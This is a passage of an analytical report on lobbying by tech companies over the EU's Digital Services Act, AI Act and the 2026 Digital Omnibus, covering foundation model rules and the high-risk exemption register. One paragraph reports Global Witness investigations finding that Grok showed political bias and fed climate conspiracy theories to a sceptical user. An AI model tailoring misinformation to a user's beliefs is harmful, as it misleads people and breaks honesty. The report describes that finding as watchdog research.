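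The law also contains rules that Google is unlikely to have wanted. Google needs users' consent before it can combine data from its different services for targeted ads, according to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *EU agrees on Digital Markets Act introducing stronger rules*. The head of the Chamber of Progress, a technology industry group, complained that the EU had written the law "to target U.S. tech companies", which suggests that the industry didn't get its way. Other businesses were lobbying for tougher rules. Spotify, which wanted lighter duties on recommender systems in the DSA, had launched a coalition with Epic Games and others to press for limits on app stores, with Apple as its main target. So corporate lobbying may also have contributed to strict clauses in the DMA.

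### Global Witness's verdict on the DSA

Global Witness published its assessment of the DSA in July 2022, on the day Parliament endorsed the law. The assessment was more positive than the group's complaints about lobbying suggested. Global Witness welcomed the advertising limits, which it said would effectively ban political microtargeting, and the requirement that very large platforms assess their risks and undergo yearly independent audits. It also approved of putting the Commission in charge of the largest platforms, since enforcement of the EU's data protection law had depended heavily on Ireland. It credited campaigners with the wording that opened data access to civil society.

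Global Witness's main complaint was that the advertising limits cover platforms where users share content, such as Facebook and YouTube, but not news websites or the display ads that Google places around the web. It called this "a major capitulation to industry lobbying". The drafts that Bailly quotes offer some evidence of the narrowing itself, because Parliament's version prohibited certain techniques outright, whereas the final clause on minors binds only "providers of online platform".

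The ban on dark patterns stayed in the law, but Global Witness judged that last-minute exemptions had made it "entirely redundant". It did not name any company as the source of those exemptions.

It also objected to how the negotiators had worked. The last trilogue lasted nearly 16 hours and ended at two in the morning, with France pressing for a deal before its Council presidency ran out. The public then waited 53 days to see the text. A session like that favours anyone who arrives with wording ready, which large companies are good at preparing. But tired people working to a deadline also write bad clauses without being lobbied, so the fact that a change came late is poor evidence of who wanted it.

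### What would show that lobbying caused a change

Bailly uses two standard methods from political science. Preference attainment compares what a lobbyist wanted with each version of the text, and process tracing attempts to reconstruct the steps between the lobbying and the result. He cites the political scientist Andreas Dür, who argues that preference attainment tends to overestimate influence and process tracing to underestimate it, so using both should give a better answer. But the two errors may not cancel out, and Bailly's process tracing depends on seven interviews, none with anyone from Google.

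Gorwa and colleagues are more pessimistic and think it may prove impossible to isolate the effect of lobbying on the final DSA. The Commission's consultation alone drew 2,863 responses, and the negotiators' preferences shifted over two years of talks. Even someone who knew all those preferences would struggle to link a change to a particular meeting. They also warn that watchdog groups tend to write more about the times companies seem to have won than about the times officials turned them down.

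That seems right for the law as a whole, but some individual clauses are easier to judge. The Council wanted to give only academics access to data before Google emailed Sweden, so that email can't explain its position. Earlier lobbying might explain it, or the governments may simply have agreed with the Commission. The Council also wanted no new limits on targeted advertising, while Parliament wanted firm ones, so they would probably have settled somewhere in between even without lobbying.

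A provision is also weaker evidence of one company's influence if many others wanted it. Almost every platform would like to protect its trade secrets, and so would several governments, so that clause is nearly useless as evidence about Google. The "profiling" wording is better evidence if it really helped Google and hurt Facebook, because few people outside Google would have had a reason to propose it. Sweden's April 2022 drafting suggestions to the Council, along with any message from Google that contained the same words, could settle the matter.

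## The AI Act: foundation models and weakening amendments

### Global Witness's own record

Global Witness does not appear to have published any analysis of lobbying on the AI Act or any position on the rules for foundation models. The most detailed evidence on both comes from Corporate Europe Observatory's *Byte by byte*. The report uses the same methods as Corporate Europe Observatory's joint report with Global Witness on the DSA, including document requests to the Swedish government.

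Global Witness has itself tested what AI chatbots tell people. *New investigation reveals political bias on X's AI chatbot* reported that Grok, the chatbot on the social network X, showed bias in the posts it suggested before a UK general election. For *AI chatbots share climate conspiracies, denial and disinformation* (2025), investigators posed as two users, one who trusted mainstream science and one who did not. Grok gave conspiracy theories about climate policy to the sceptic, ChatGPT named some climate deniers but added warnings, and Meta AI treated both users much the same. The group asked regulators to scrutinise how chatbots personalise their answers and how their design encourages harmful behaviour, but did not mention the AI Act.

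The clearest record of Global Witness's view on the Act is its signature on Amnesty International's *Joint statement*, which 127 organisations issued in November 2025, shortly before the Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus. Corporate Europe Observatory, LobbyControl and People vs Big Tech also signed, as did WITNESS, a separate organisation with a similar name. The signatories asked the Commission to stop reopening the EU's data protection, privacy and AI laws, to commit to rights-based rules with strong enforcement, and to give civil society and affected communities a real say.

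On the AI Act, the signatories objected that the Omnibus would delay penalties for selling dangerous AI systems. They also warned that companies could "unilaterally and secretly exempt themselves from all obligations". This warning is partly overstated, because the Act already let companies exempt some systems, and only from the high-risk duties. The new risk from the Omnibus was the loss of the public record of those exemptions. The signatories criticised the data, energy and water that AI training consumes, but took no position on what the makers of foundation models should have to test or disclose.

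Global Witness did not sign the civil society statements on the AI Act from July 2023, September 2023 and July 2025. That doesn't show it disagreed with them, since groups skip joint letters for many reasons, including a lack of staff. People vs Big Tech signed a 2026 letter defending the public register of exemptions, but that doesn't commit Global Witness to the letter's position.

### The foundation model dispute

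The Commission's 2021 draft regulated AI by its use, which made it unclear who was responsible for a model with many uses. A firm that built a hiring tool on another company's model would have had to meet the high-risk rules, even if it knew little about how the model worked. In late 2022 the Council proposed applying some of those rules to general-purpose systems, but left the difficult details to the Commission.

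In March 2023, soon after ChatGPT appeared, Parliament's lead negotiators, Brando Benifei and Dragoș Tudorache, proposed treating systems that write complex text without human oversight as high-risk. Axel Voss, a conservative member, objected that this would cover many activities that "are not risky at all". Parliament settled on a narrower text in June. Its Article 28b would have required developers of foundation models to show regulators how they dealt with foreseeable risks to health, safety, rights, the environment and democracy. Developers of generative models would also have had to disclose that their output was machine-made and publish a summary of the copyrighted material used in training. A Stanford University study found that most providers fell well short of these requirements, so the companies had a financial reason to avoid them.

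Corporate Europe Observatory counted 277 meetings on AI that members of Parliament logged in 2023, up to 12 October. Industry and trade associations had 185 of them, or two thirds, compared with 56% in 2019–2022. Civil society had about a tenth. March was the busiest month, with 67 meetings. At the Commission, industry had 84 of the 97 meetings that senior officials held on AI that year, which the group reports as 86%. Civil society organisations had twelve, and Google alone had ten.

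The Commission figure is more lopsided than the 75% industry share for the DSA and DMA, but "industry" here includes European firms that wanted to use AI as well as the companies that sold it. Corporate Europe Observatory suggests the March lobbying led Parliament to narrow its text. The timing is consistent with this. However, Voss had his own objections, and Parliament still adopted duties for foundation models that the Commission's draft lacked.

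Once the trilogues began, the companies turned to national governments. Microsoft and Google wanted most of the rules to apply to uses of AI rather than to the models themselves. Meta sent governments a 134-page document that copied the negotiators' four-column format, with "Meta's suggestion" in place of the draft agreement. Few campaign groups could have afforded to produce anything similar.

By October, negotiators were considering a special tier for "very capable" models, with checks by outside auditors. This became public on 17 October, but Microsoft had already argued in a paper dated 13 October for covering only "the most capable category". Corporate Europe Observatory concludes that Microsoft had inside knowledge of the talks. That is plausible, but Google had asked for a focus on the most capable models in early September, so the phrase alone doesn't prove it. A few days after Microsoft's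 paper, Google asked negotiators to reject the new tier.

### Mistral and the three governments

In November 2023, France, Germany and Italy opposed legal duties for foundation models and proposed codes of conduct instead. Parliament's negotiators walked out of a meeting over the dispute, and for a few weeks the whole Act seemed at risk.

France hoped that Mistral AI, a start-up launched that May, would become a European rival to OpenAI. Mistral had eighteen employees and had raised €105 million within four weeks of its founding. Its lobbyist was Cédric O, a former French digital minister who had advised the company from the start. He wrote that Parliament's rules would effectively ban European language models. According to Corporate Europe Observatory's *Big Tech lobbying is derailing the AI Act* (2023), O played a key role in persuading the French government and helped start an open letter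 against the rules, which 150 European companies signed. Germany also had a start-up to protect, Aleph Alpha, which had recently raised $500 million.

Corporate Europe Observatory's *Big Tech lobbying should not derail the AI Act* (2023) nevertheless describes the governments' change of position as "the result of Big Tech's intense lobbying". The group's own evidence points at least as much to Mistral. The group notes that Mistral's founders had worked for Google and Meta, and that Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, had invested in the company. But Mistral had its own interest in avoiding compliance costs that Google could bear more easily. An academic commentary in Verfassungsblog (2023) also treats the dispute as part of Big Tech's lobbying, but it draws on Corporate Europe Observatory's reports, so it adds little independent support.

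Industry also had substantive arguments. The trade association DigitalEurope and its co-signatories pointed out in their *Joint statement* (2023) that only 8% of European companies used AI, against a Commission target of 75% by 2030. If the rules made models more expensive or kept them out of Europe, the firms building on them would suffer too. Google compared regulating models to supervising how a factory builds a car instead of crash-testing the finished car. This argument has some merit, because the same model can suggest recipes or screen benefit claimants, and only the screening threatens anyone's rights.

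The argument is weak because a firm building on a model can't correct bias in training data it has never seen. Rules on uses alone would hold that firm responsible for faults that only the model's developer could fix. Europe's low use of AI in 2023 is also poor evidence against the rules, because they did not yet exist. In a letter to the negotiators, Avaaz and other groups rejected "self-administered voluntary codes of conduct" as insufficient for general-purpose models.

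### The two-tier rules

The December 2023 deal kept legal duties for developers of general-purpose models and divided them into two tiers. Every developer must keep technical documentation, give information to firms that build on the model, follow a policy on EU copyright law and publish a summary of the model's training content. Developers of models with "systemic risk" must also test them, reduce the risks they find, report serious incidents and keep the models secure. The Act presumes systemic risk if training a model took more than 10²⁵ computing operations. Developers of open-source models are exempt from some of the basic duties unless their models pose systemic risk.

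The table compares these rules with the requests that Corporate Europe Observatory found in the companies' papers.

| Request in 2023 | Company | Final AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| Cover only the most capable models | Google, Microsoft | No. Basic duties apply to the others too |
| Remove references to independent experts | Microsoft | Mostly. Developers must test systemic-risk models, but the Act doesn't require them to use outside testers |
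| Exempt models that are not on the market | Microsoft | Largely, for research, development and prototyping |
| Limit transparency duties to images, audio and video, or to deepfakes | Microsoft, Google | No. They also cover chatbots and generated text |
| Drop the copyright disclosure | Google, Microsoft, Meta | No. Developers must publish a summary of training content |
| Drop or narrow environmental reporting | Google, Microsoft, Meta | Mostly. Developers record energy use, but need not publish it |

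Before the December deal, Corporate Europe Observatory wrote that Big Tech had "largely succeeded" in keeping requirements off foundation models. The final text is less favourable to the companies than the group expected. The companies won valuable concessions, especially on outside testing, but the French, German and Italian position would have given them far more.

The Act left the details to a code of practice, so lobbying continued there. In March 2025, lawmakers who had shaped the Act feared that the Commission would weaken its rules under pressure from US companies and the Trump administration (Fortune, 2025). Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl found that Big Tech had "structural advantages" from early in the drafting (Agence Europe, *Two NGOs denounce intensive lobbying by digital giants*). Supervision of the model developers has since begun, and by November 2026 the Commission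 was questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*).

### How companies can exempt a high-risk system

Companies won a bigger concession on the rules for high-risk systems than on foundation models, though the high-risk rules attracted less attention. Under Article 6 of the Commission's draft, a system was high-risk if its purpose appeared on a list covering areas such as employment, education, public services and policing. Uber complained that this covered every AI system used in employment, with no "case-by-case assessment". The complaint was reasonable, because software that only files job applications by date doesn't decide who gets hired.

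Both Parliament and the Council then added exceptions. The Council's 2022 text exempted systems whose output was "purely accessory" to a decision. Parliament's text let a company notify the authorities that its system posed no significant risk and that the high-risk duties therefore did not apply. Microsoft supported Parliament's approach but, instead of notification, wanted companies to keep their assessments on file and show them to the authorities on request.

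During the trilogues, the Commission proposed a list of conditions for escaping the high-risk category, and companies would judge for themselves whether they met the conditions. More than a hundred civil society organisations called the proposal a "dangerous loophole". Parliament's legal service warned that it left companies "wide room" to decide and seemed to conflict with the purpose of the Act. The negotiators made some adjustments and agreed to the idea in principle in late October 2023.

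The final Article 6(3) exempts a listed system that poses no significant risk because it does one of four things:

- It performs a narrow procedural task, such as turning documents into structured data.
- It improves work that a person has already finished, for example by polishing the language of a letter.
- It looks for unusual patterns in past decisions, such as a teacher's grades, without replacing human review.
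- It prepares material for someone else's assessment, for instance by translating it.

A system that profiles people always counts as high-risk, so a company can't lawfully exempt a tool that ranks job applicants by profiling them. But the company itself first decides whether its system is exempt, and it may be wrong or dishonest. Article 49(2) therefore required companies to list each exempted system in a public EU database, with their reasons and the countries where they sold it. Regulators, journalists and rejected applicants could then see which companies had used the exemption and challenge them.

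The Digital Omnibus would have deleted Article 49(2). Companies would still have had to document their reasons and show them to authorities on request, which is almost exactly what Microsoft wanted in 2023. In *The AI Omnibus* (2026), European Digital Rights (EDRi) and eight other groups point out that the authorities might not have known which companies to ask.

Parliament and the Council rejected the deletion in their deal of 7 May 2026. Companies must still register exempted systems, but the public entry no longer has to include the reasons for the exemption or the countries where the system is sold. EDRi credits pressure from civil society with saving the register but still regards the result as a weakening of the Act.

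### The rest of the Omnibus

The amendments entered into force on 27 July 2026 as Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. They postpone the duties for most listed high-risk uses from August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and those for AI in regulated products from August 2027 to 2 August 2028. Systems on the market before the December 2027 deadline may escape the duties unless their makers change them substantially, which gives companies a reason to launch early.

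The amendments also move AI in machinery out of the Act's general high-risk rules and into separate machinery legislation. EDRi attributes this to pressure from industry and the German government. But some of the changes are stricter than the original Act: they ban AI systems that generate non-consensual intimate images or child sexual abuse material, and they give the Commission's AI Office a larger enforcement role, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). EDRi accepts that the harms the new bans target are severe, but thinks the EU drafted the bans too quickly and used the wrong procedure.

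EDRi also criticises how the Commission prepared the proposal, saying officials relied heavily on "reality check" discussions with industry and made no proper use of the Advisory Forum, a body the Act set up to bring in outside views. Uuk reports that the forum adopted its rules of procedure only at its second meeting, on 16 November 2026, so it probably wasn't ready to advise on a proposal published a year earlier. That may excuse the Commission for not using the forum, but not for failing to consult the same groups in another way.

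### Matching the Omnibus to lobbying papers

*Article by article, how Big Tech shaped the EU's roll-back* (2026), by Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, compares the Commission's proposals with industry's written requests. The closest match is on registration. Dot Europe, a trade association with Big Tech members, asked that companies using the Article 6(3) exemption not have to register under Article 49. DigitalEurope wanted to abolish the registration of AI systems altogether.

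Two other requests match the proposals on the AI Act. CCIA and DigitalEurope wanted to delay the Act, or its high-risk rules, until at least 12 months after the relevant standards or guidance appeared, while Meta wanted to pause the whole Act. Google and another trade association, the Information Technology Industry Council, wanted to let developers of all AI systems and general-purpose models use sensitive personal data to detect bias. The original Act allowed this only for high-risk systems, and the final amendments extend it to other systems and to models.

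As with the DSA, a match between a lobbying request and a change only suggests influence, and it is stronger evidence when few others wanted the change. Dot Europe's narrow, technical request is the best example. The delay is weaker evidence, because late standards gave governments and smaller companies their own reasons to want more time. The case for using sensitive data is more mixed. A developer can't easily check whether a system treats ethnic groups differently without knowing people's ethnicity, but the two groups cite research finding that correcting for such bias often doesn't work.

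Some of the data protection examples fit less well. Google wanted companies to be able to refuse requests for personal data that would take "disproportionate effort", but the Commission proposed letting them refuse requests that abuse the right of access. Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl themselves think that insurers' lobbying was decisive on automated decisions. The two groups also concentrate on requests that the Commission adopted, a bias in watchdogs' work that Gorwa and colleagues warned about. Industry did not get everything it wanted on foundation models from the Omnibus, even though the European consumer organisation BEUC described the proposal as "almost to the exclusive benefit of Big Tech". One industry group complained to Euronews (2025) that it had left the computing threshold for systemic-risk models unchanged and had not fixed the Act's copyright wording.

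Google, Meta and Microsoft did not respond to the allegations, and CCIA declined to comment, according to the Business and Human Rights Centre's *EU: NGOs accuse technology companies*. DigitalEurope rejected claims that Corporate Europe Observatory made in a separate report on the planned Digital Fairness Act. The centre published joint replies where organisations had commented on both reports, so it is unclear whether DigitalEurope's rejection also applies to the Omnibus.
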